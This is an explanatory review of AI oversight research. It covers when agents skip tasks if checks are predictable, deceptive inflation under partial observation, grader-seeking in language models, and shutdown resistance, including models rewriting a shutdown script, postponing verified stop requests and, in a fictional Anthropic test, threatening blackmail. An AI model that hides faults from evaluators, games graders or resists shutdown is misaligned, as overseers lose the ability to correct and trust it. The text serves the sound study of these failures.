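Suppose the household robot learns only from the penalties it receives, and can save time by not rinsing the plates. This shortcut gains g points, the owner checks with probability p, and the robot loses L points if the owner catches it. Compared with rinsing, the shortcut earns g − pL on average. It is not worthwhile if

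pL > g, or p > g/L

If g is 0.5 and L is 10, the owner has to check on more than 5% of evenings. Checking on 10% makes the shortcut worth −0.5 points on average. But if the owner notices unrinsed plates in only 40% of those checks, the expected penalty falls from 1 point to 0.4, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile.

If the robot can predict checks, the expected penalty for skipping a task must exceed the gain in every situation the robot can distinguish, not just on average. Suppose the owner's car is in the drive on 20% of evenings, and the owner checks on half of those evenings and never on the others, so the overall rate is 10%. A robot that can't see the drive rinses the plates every evening. A robot that can see it rinses them when the car is there, because the expected penalty is 5 points, and skips the rinse on the other 80% of evenings. If p(o) is the chance of a check given the robot's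 observation o, L is the penalty and g is the gain from skipping, the owner needs p(o)L > g for every o.

The absent-supervisor grid is the extreme case, where the chance of punishment is either 0 or 1 and the agent knows which. If the agent couldn't tell, the short route would earn 29 points on average and the long route 40, so the agent would take the long one.

**Influence.** Suppose the robot can sacrifice k points to reduce the chance of a check from p to p′. Doing this and then taking the shortcut earns g − k − p′L. If hiding the plates in a cupboard loses 0.1 points and reduces the chance of a check from 10% to 1%, the total is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.3, so the robot hides the plates. A penalty above 40 would make this unprofitable. But if the robot can reduce the chance to zero, no penalty will deter it as long as hiding the plates loses fewer points than the shortcut gains.

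**Large penalties.** Raising L may let an owner check very rarely, but false alarms can then give even a well-behaved robot a reason to avoid inspection. Suppose L is 1,000, the owner checks on 1% of evenings, and 1% of checks wrongly find a fault. A robot that always rinses the plates loses an average of 0.1 points per evening. With γ = 0.99, this adds up to a discounted loss of 10 points over the long run.

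The condition also assumes that the robot knows the shortcut's average result. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.5 gives a lot of weight to recent evenings. Suppose it values the shortcut at 0.5 relative to rinsing, and the owner then catches it, for a total of −9.5. The estimate drops to −4.5. Each time the robot tries the shortcut without being checked, the estimate moves halfway back towards 0.5. After four such tries it is about 0.19, and the robot again prefers the shortcut. With a 10% chance of a check, the probability that four tries in a row go unchecked is about 66%. The robot can therefore keep returning to the shortcut even though rinsing is better on average. A smaller learning rate reduces this problem but makes the robot slower to learn from the first penalty.

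### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who check an agent's behaviour may still miss something important. In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues developed a theory of what happens when human evaluators compare an agent's behaviour from incomplete observations, but the designer trains the agent as if the evaluators had seen everything. In their theory, an evaluator scores each observation by averaging the scores of the possible events behind it. Training then favours the policy with the highest average rating, which may not be the one with the highest true score.

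For example, suppose the owner looks into the kitchen from the doorway each evening. A mat covers part of the floor. When the floor looks dry, the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the mat hides a puddle, and so rates the evening at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3. The robot spills water on 20% of evenings and has these choices:

| What happened | What the robot does | What the owner sees | True score | Rating |
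|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spill | Stops work | Dry floor and mat | 4 | 3 |
| No spill | Photographs the floor under the mat | Dry floor, mat and photograph | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Spill | Mops it up | Damp floor | 2 | 2 |
| Spill | Pulls the mat over it | Dry floor and mat | −6 | 3 |

The best policy is to mop if there was a spill and stop work if there wasn't. Training on the ratings instead teaches the robot to cover the puddle if there was a spill and take photographs if there wasn't.

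| | Average rating | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Policy trained on the ratings | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work, as with the mat. In overjustification, it gives up true reward to correct the evaluator's underestimate, as with the photographs, which are accurate but leave the owner worse off.

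They prove that if training on the ratings produces a policy that is worse than the best one, at least one of these failures must be present. Let E⁺ be a policy's average overestimate and E⁻ its average underestimate. For any policy,

average rating − average true score = E⁺ − E⁻

The trained policy's rating is at least as high as the best policy's, and its true score is lower. The left side is therefore larger for the trained policy, so its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ lower. In the example, E⁺ rises from 0 to 1.8 and E⁻ falls from 0.8 to 0.

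The owner can improve the result by learning how the robot behaves. If it always takes photographs when there was no spill, a dry floor without a photograph means a hidden puddle. Once the owner rates that case at −6 and retrains the robot, it will mop up its spills, but it will also keep taking photographs, because stopping would earn −6. The average true score rises to 3.2, which is still 0.4 below the best. Lang and colleagues show that an accurate model of what evaluators can see and believe is sometimes enough to recover the true scores from their choices. In other cases, different true scores would lead to the same choices, so more ratings of the same kind don't help.

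### Comparing the designs that prevent it

| Design | Motive it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the monitor's state | Saving bad behaviour for unsupervised times | The agent can't infer the state from other clues |
| Make checks the agent can't influence | Avoiding or weakening a check | Penalties are large enough, and checks find the problem |
| Score unseen steps with a reward model | Treating an unseen penalty as zero | The visible rewards are true and apply to unseen cases |
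| Remove monitoring costs | Escaping the cost of being monitored | The designer has found all the costs |

If the agent in the absent-supervisor grid can't see whether the supervisor is present, supervision becomes a random audit. Leike and colleagues let their agent see this, partly to represent clues that a designer can't remove. Language models may find such clues in the wording of a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often an open model wrote that it might be in a test. This almost never happened during the initial training on text. It became much more common after training on example answers, almost disappeared after training on preferences, and rose again during reinforcement learning. The rate roughly doubled between two versions whose only difference was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

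A second drawback of hiding the state is that the robot can't plan its exploration around when its owner is at home. Parisi and colleagues point out that a robot with this information can save unfamiliar actions for those times and act cautiously otherwise.

Leike and colleagues also suggest leaving the state visible but adding a penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how much the agent's actions reveal about whether the supervisor is present. With a large enough penalty, the agent takes the same route in both cases, but not necessarily the right one. If the supervisor is present in 10% of episodes, always taking the short route earns 41 visible points on average, compared with 40 for the long route. The agent then misbehaves even when the supervisor is present, so the supervisor can see the problem and correct the reward.

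The owner should decide at random whether to check, after the robot has acted and using a device it can't reach, so that the robot can't influence the decision. Decoupled approval separates the rating from the executed action for a similar reason. Random checks also give a reward model a fair sample of the rewards. The owner still has to observe the whole result, because a look from the doorway misses a puddle under the mat whether the check is random or scheduled.

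Scoring unseen steps with a reward model is the only design in the table that teaches the agent what unobserved actions are worth. It works without the threat of punishment, but errors can persist where nobody is watching. If the owner can reach those places, random checks there could expose the errors.

Removing penalties for being monitored makes the agent at best indifferent to monitoring. Even if the designer sets the explicit penalty to zero, a slow camera check may still delay a reward, and false alarms may still lower it. Rewarding the agent for being monitored may lead it to spend time in front of the camera instead of working.

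### Do language models work for the grader?

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a grader, an automatic process that scores their answers, for example by running tests on a program. A model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Both strategies earn full marks as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The method has three steps:

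1. Train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite.
2. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Measure how often each copy uses each style.

If the model follows the grader, its style changes with the grader's supposed preference. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because an earlier version, which described one party at a time, gave misleading results. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues then tested the improved method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified that party.

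They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the run on harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

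| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late-stage rate of 87% was close to the rate before the model read any documents, so telling the model that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, whereas telling it that the grader rewards honesty changed a lot. This fits with the model already expecting the grader to reward finishing. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

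Hiding every mention of a grader may not be enough to stop a model from considering one. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

These experiments changed what the models believed a grader wanted, but not whether they believed a grader was present, so they don't show how the models would behave if they thought nobody would score them. Højmark and colleagues predict that reward-seekers may do badly in that situation because the approval they pursue no longer exists. The o3 results also come from one family of models, mainly on coding tasks, and the models' lack of safety training limits what the results imply about released models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward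 seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published stages from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no measurable shift towards the grader.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A theory of how habits spread during training may help explain such differences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour spreads according to how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The report used one learning constant, fitted to a single run, to predict reward gains across 318 training runs. Starting frequency alone was informative, but some behaviours became far more or less common during training.

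A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 batches, divided equally among n kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick that earns full marks. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, earns full marks on every kind of task, but the model is initially a million times less likely to use it than to use the trick. Each batch on which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by e^0.02. A trick gains weight in only 1,000/n batches, while the general strategy does so in all 1,000.

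| Kinds of task | Final weight of the general strategy relative to each trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 66 |

Every row has the same amount of training, so more variety gives each trick less practice, and the general strategy can overtake the tricks despite starting out less likely. *Physics of RL* studies this hypothesis in a more careful toy model and finds that enough variety can compensate for a very low starting probability. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that learning on one task must carry over to the others. Otherwise, the general strategy in the table would also gain weight in only 1,000/n batches per kind of task, and it would stay a million times less likely.

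*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring training pressures. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This prediction concerns the direction of a training pressure, and doesn't show that varied training has made any particular model a reward-seeker or that such a model would misbehave when unobserved.

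Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that could earn equally high reward, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Sincerely trying to do what the developers want is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so adding more tasks of that kind can't favour either motive. When the grader is faulty, the model that follows the grader earns more.

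## Interruption in agents that plan and in language models

The theorems on Q-learning and Safe Sarsa show that interruptions need not distort the values an agent learns from experience. They don't cover an agent that works out the effect of a shutdown in advance. Suppose the household robot's model predicts that its owner will press the stop button at eight o'clock on 80% of evenings. Washing up after eight is worth 4 points, and taping over the button loses 0.5. The robot expects 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points if it leaves the button alone and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 if it tapes over it. A robot that plans this way will tape over the button on its first evening, before anyone has interrupted it.

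The robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a wish to survive, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A designer could delete the button from the robot's model, but a robot that keeps learning how the house works would learn about the button again.

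Language models raise a different difficulty because they are trained on text about shutdown long before anyone interrupts them during a task. Developers then often train them with policy-gradient methods, for which nobody has proved an indifference result like the one for Q-learning. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) distinguishes how interventions are treated during training from how the finished policy behaves. The finished policy may still avoid interruption even if no update ever penalised it.

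### Is resistance the default?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) argues that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Training determines which rewards an agent pursues in the states it visited, but not in other states. Suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or move to any of nine other new states, each of which it can keep returning to. If the agent discounts later rewards very little, then for every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any of the nine gives a function that favours carrying on. If all the functions that fit the training data are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is therefore at most 1 in 10.

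In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Modern networks apply what they learn to similar cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. This is a good objection to the figure of 1 in 10, though the robot that watered cacti shows that networks can also learn the wrong lesson and apply it to new cases.

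The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that doesn't depend on unfamiliar states. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes the situation. A dog may want to eat what it has found on the pavement and still drop it when told to. A request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. This reply works for agents that give weight to what people want, but it doesn't cover agents that give those wishes no weight, which are the main reason designers want an off switch.

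### Paying the agent for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong proposed using a compensatory reward to remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown, an idea Soares and colleagues also studied. The designer adds a correcting term to the agent's utility so that it expects the same total whether or not it is shut down. If a robot expects 30 more points this week when left running and 0 when stopped, the correcting term adds 30 points when it is stopped. The robot then won't give up even half a point to block the shutdown button.

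The correction has to track the robot's expectations closely. If the robot comes to expect 31 points and the compensation stays at 30, it gains 1 point by taping over the button and loses only 0.5. If the compensation is 32, the robot gains by provoking its owner into pressing the button.

Even perfect compensation only makes the agent indifferent to interruption, and Soares and colleagues wanted more. In Thorstad's summary, their agent should tolerate or help with correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A compensated robot expects 30 points whether or not the button works, so it has no reason to repair a broken button.

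*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists several other proposals. One makes shutdown the agent's goal and useful work the means of reaching it, but the agent might find a quicker way to get itself shut down, such as misbehaving. Another puts a time limit on the agent's goals, so that it prefers to stop after a certain period.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

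Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent a reason to keep its off switch. In their game, the robot wants whatever is best for its owner but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can go ahead with a plan, propose the plan and let the owner decide whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

Suppose the robot is thinking of rearranging the kitchen cupboards. It believes there is a 70% chance that this is worth 5 points to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −8.

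| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (70%) | If the plan is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 5 | −8 | 1.1 |
| Propose it and wait | 5 | 0 (owner switches it off) | 3.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the plan's value to the owner and π(U) is the chance that the owner allows a plan of that value. Here Δ is 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. If the owner always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

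This works because the owner's decision carries information. If a cat turned the robot off half the time by sitting on the switch, whatever the robot was planning, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 points, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Owners also make mistakes. The next table assumes that the owner makes the wrong decision equally often for good and bad plans.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of going ahead | Value of asking a perfect owner | Robot asks if the owner's error rate is below |
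|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| 95% | 4.35 | 4.75 | 7.8% |
| 99% | 4.87 | 4.95 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Some of this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot relies on its own confidence, which may be misplaced. A robot that is wrongly 99% sure of a bad plan will override an owner who errs 2% of the time, and this is when the owner needs the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the opposite problem, in which a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use.

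Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, tested how a robot's learning method affects whether it defers to a person. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues add that the usual way of collecting preferences can make people look less rational than they are. Someone made to choose between two answers they can't rank may choose differently the next time, and the robot will treat the inconsistency as an error.

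The original game also assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid shutdown even when its owner is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot is about to clean a worktop. Only the robot knows whether its cleaner is mild or strong, and only the owner knows whether the worktop is sealed. All four combinations are equally likely.

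| Value of cleaning | Sealed | Unsealed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cleaner | 4 | 2 |
| Strong cleaner | 4 | −10 |

If the robot always asks, the owner allows the cleaning when the worktop is sealed and stops it when the worktop is unsealed, because cleaning an unsealed worktop scores either 2 or −10, an average of −4. This policy averages 2 points overall. The average rises to 2.5 if the robot asks only when the cleaner is strong and otherwise cleans without asking, so a robot that serves its owner perfectly will sometimes act without giving the owner a chance to stop it.

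In this example, the robot could do just as well by telling the owner which cleaner it has and then waiting, but that doesn't work in general. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that a limited communication channel can make the robot defer less often by allowing new joint strategies.

### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own proposal is to train the agent to have no preference about when shutdown happens, rather than to make it want the right thing about shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories (courses of action) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

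To train this, they let the agent run through the same small task many times and reduce the reward for repeating a length. The agent collects coins on a grid, and can press a button that delays shutdown. A coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- i is the number of the current run.
- a is how many earlier runs had the same length as this one.
- k is the number of possible lengths.
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length.
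- λ is a constant below 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments.

In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button to extend the run. Dividing each coin's value by m, the most the agent can collect in a run of that length, makes both worth 1. If the agent presses the button in all 32 runs of a series, its reward falls to 0.20 by the last run, where a short run would have earned 5.1. Its total is about 16, while an agent that chooses between the two lengths at random with equal probability averages about 33. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember earlier runs.

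A further result of Thornley's links this pattern of preferences to shutdown. Together with some other conditions, the pattern implies that the agent never accepts a loss just to make one run length more likely than another. Suppose a robot left alone has an even chance of a short run worth 10 or a long run worth 20, for an average of 15. By giving up 1 point in either case, it can raise the chance of the long run to 90%, and its average to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18. An ordinary agent accepts this trade, but a neutral agent declines it because it compares runs of the same length, and the trade lowers the short run from 10 to 9 and the long run from 20 to 19.

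Thornley and colleagues first tested the reward on simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). Cullen and colleagues then used it to train neural networks on 976 grids for 100 million steps, and tested them on 200 new grids. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose. On the new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness. They were 11% more useful than conventionally trained agents when both were trained with the PPO algorithm, and 18% more useful with A2C. The conventional agents did better on the training grids, so the randomness may have kept the other agents from overfitting.

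A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. On 500 new prompts, the models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for any given length. Doing so always raised the overall expected score.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
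| Probability of choosing the longer run, with no uncertainty | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The training prompts involved no chances of shutdown, so the last two rows show that the training generalized to a new kind of choice. Llama generalized too far and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a better score at every length. The experimenters measured the probabilities of labelled answers, so the results don't show what an agent with real tools would do. A 30% chance of interfering would also be far too high for an off switch that people rely on.

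Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents can perform poorly. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 100, a neutral agent still picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the everyday sense too, because in an uncertain world they act as if the chance of shutdown at each moment were fixed, and continue with their task. Nobody has yet tested this claim in an experiment.

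The proposal also doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents to carry on its work after it stops. In a reply to a reader, a co-author concedes that the structure of the agent's preferences doesn't guarantee it won't do this, but expects that a neutral agent wouldn't accept any loss to do it secretly, so people would probably notice.

### Absolute priority for stopping

Benavoli and colleagues propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should come before everything else the agent values. A large finite bonus for obeying isn't enough. If the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 4, an agent that expects to complete 26 more tasks gains 104 by ignoring the instruction. With an infinite bonus, the agent can no longer tell a task worth 4 points from one worth 1, because infinity plus 4 equals infinity plus 1.

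The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which gives each option two scores, one for following the shutdown instruction and one for the task. The agent compares task scores only if the shutdown scores are equal.

| Option, after an instruction to stop | Obeys | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 1 | 0 |
| Put the plates away safely, then stop | 1 | 2 |
| Block the stop and finish 1,000 tasks | 0 | 4,000 |

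If both ways of stopping count as obeying, the agent puts the plates away and stops. Without an instruction to stop, staying on gets the higher first score, so the agent has no reason to shut itself down.

Absolute rules are difficult to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an agent with an absolute rule against killing, which could never drive a car because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider an instruction to stop much clearer. But a planner that ranks its options by the probability of obeying future instructions has a similar problem. It would spend every evening testing its button instead of washing the dishes if that raised the probability from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. Their model also leaves out time. It specifies what the agent should do once an instruction exists, but doesn't address an agent that acts earlier so that nobody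 gives one.

They also leave the implementation to future work. An agent that learned the priority from examples could easily get it wrong. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent will learn whichever response is more common in the examples, and either always resist shutdown or always seek it.

### Language models told to stop during a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by rewriting the script. According to Thorstad's account, three models resisted 88% to 95% of the time, and clearer instructions had a large effect:

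| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Benavoli and colleagues note that most of the models also resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user writes anything. Developers usually treat this text as having priority over the user's messages, but putting a rule there doesn't give it the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose.

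### Shutdown requests in recorded work

These rates come from one artificial task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turned records of ordinary software work into shutdown tests. It cut each record off at some point, added a request to stop, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first have the request's digital signature checked to confirm that the trusted operator sent it.

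The records covered 50 bug-fixing tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 50 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 50 real sessions between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten cut-off points per record gave 63,000 tests. The first three columns of figures show how often each model failed to stop. The fourth shows that rate when the experimenters removed the signature check and the instructions that went with it. The last column covers tests in which a file or query result that the model read contained a planted false request, so stopping was the mistake.

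| Model | Bug fixing | Command line | Real sessions | Command line, no signature check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
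| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, ignoring a request to stop can be sensible, because the request may be planted. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests in the command-line tasks but obeyed only one of the planted ones, while Gemini stopped for almost every request. With the check, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request in those tasks. A designer who wants an agent to stop reliably must therefore give it a way to recognise who is asking.

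In the real sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In most of the failures on the two benchmarks, the model simply issued its next command, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

The tests measure single responses, and the experimenters blocked any further commands, so no model escaped a shutdown. Models also could not prevent the request to stop from arriving, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to make that request would still get a perfect score.

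### Task completion, unclear instructions or self-preservation

Researchers disagree about why models fail to stop. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that ambiguous instructions could explain the behaviour in Schlatter and colleagues' test. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped, although a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more.

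When a model confirms a request and carries on anyway, ambiguity can't explain the failure. In one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished fix was still "unsubmitted". In 26% of the failures in the real sessions, the model put the task first. When the request was a warning about the token budget, which limits how much text a model may process, Kimi treated it as a deadline and hurried to apply its fix. In all three sets of records, failures were rarest when the model was told that the task had been cancelled. This fits well with the explanation that models carry on in order to finish the task, because cancellation removes that reason, although the cancellation message also differed from the others in its wording.

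A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its behavior, and models gave no reason for more than half of the failures on the bug-fixing tasks. Davaripour (2026) likewise warns in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive. Davaripour also cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

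The best-known evidence for self-preservation comes from an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the scenario was fictional and included such convenient material for blackmail, but unclear instructions are not a plausible explanation for the threat.

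For the tests on unfinished work, the evidence favours explaining the models' resistance by a mixture of unclear instructions and an attachment to finishing the task. That attachment should still worry a designer, because the planning robot that tapes over its button also has no goal beyond the washing-up. Højmark and colleagues found that one model came to favour its grader during training. This suggests a possible source of the attachment, since graders usually reward finished work, but the shutdown tests didn't examine it. The tests also gave the models their goals in the prompt, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a model pursuing a goal it had picked up in training might resist more.

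### What the 2026 Singapore Consensus asks for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agreement among more than 100 contributors on research priorities. Its companion report makes interruptibility one of ten principles for managing AI agents. The report uses the term broadly to mean that operators can stop or reverse an agent's actions at any point by means the agent can't tamper with.

Under the principle, developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system, and allow responses between doing nothing and shutting the agent down completely, such as slowing or isolating it. The organisation that deploys the agent decides when to intervene. Whoever controls the computers it runs on is responsible for undoing its effects where necessary.

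Orseau and Armstrong's definition concerns only what the agent learns, so a robot with a broken stop button could meet it. Conversely, a language model in a well-built container could meet the Singapore principle even if it would disable the controls given the chance. The two conflict on one point, because the proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep ignoring an occasional interruption, which is unacceptable to an operator who must be able to stop the agent at any point.

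The principle also applies to harm that has already happened. If an agent has deleted half of a company's files, a learning rule that makes the agent indifferent to being stopped will not restore them.

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI system requires more than a working switch. The European Union's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, but doesn't specify who may use it, on what evidence, or who is responsible for a failure to act. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. The missing element was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise it for informational and economic harms, and mostly the technical means for agents. An agent may run on several machines and services at once, so its work can continue elsewhere after it is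 stopped in one place.
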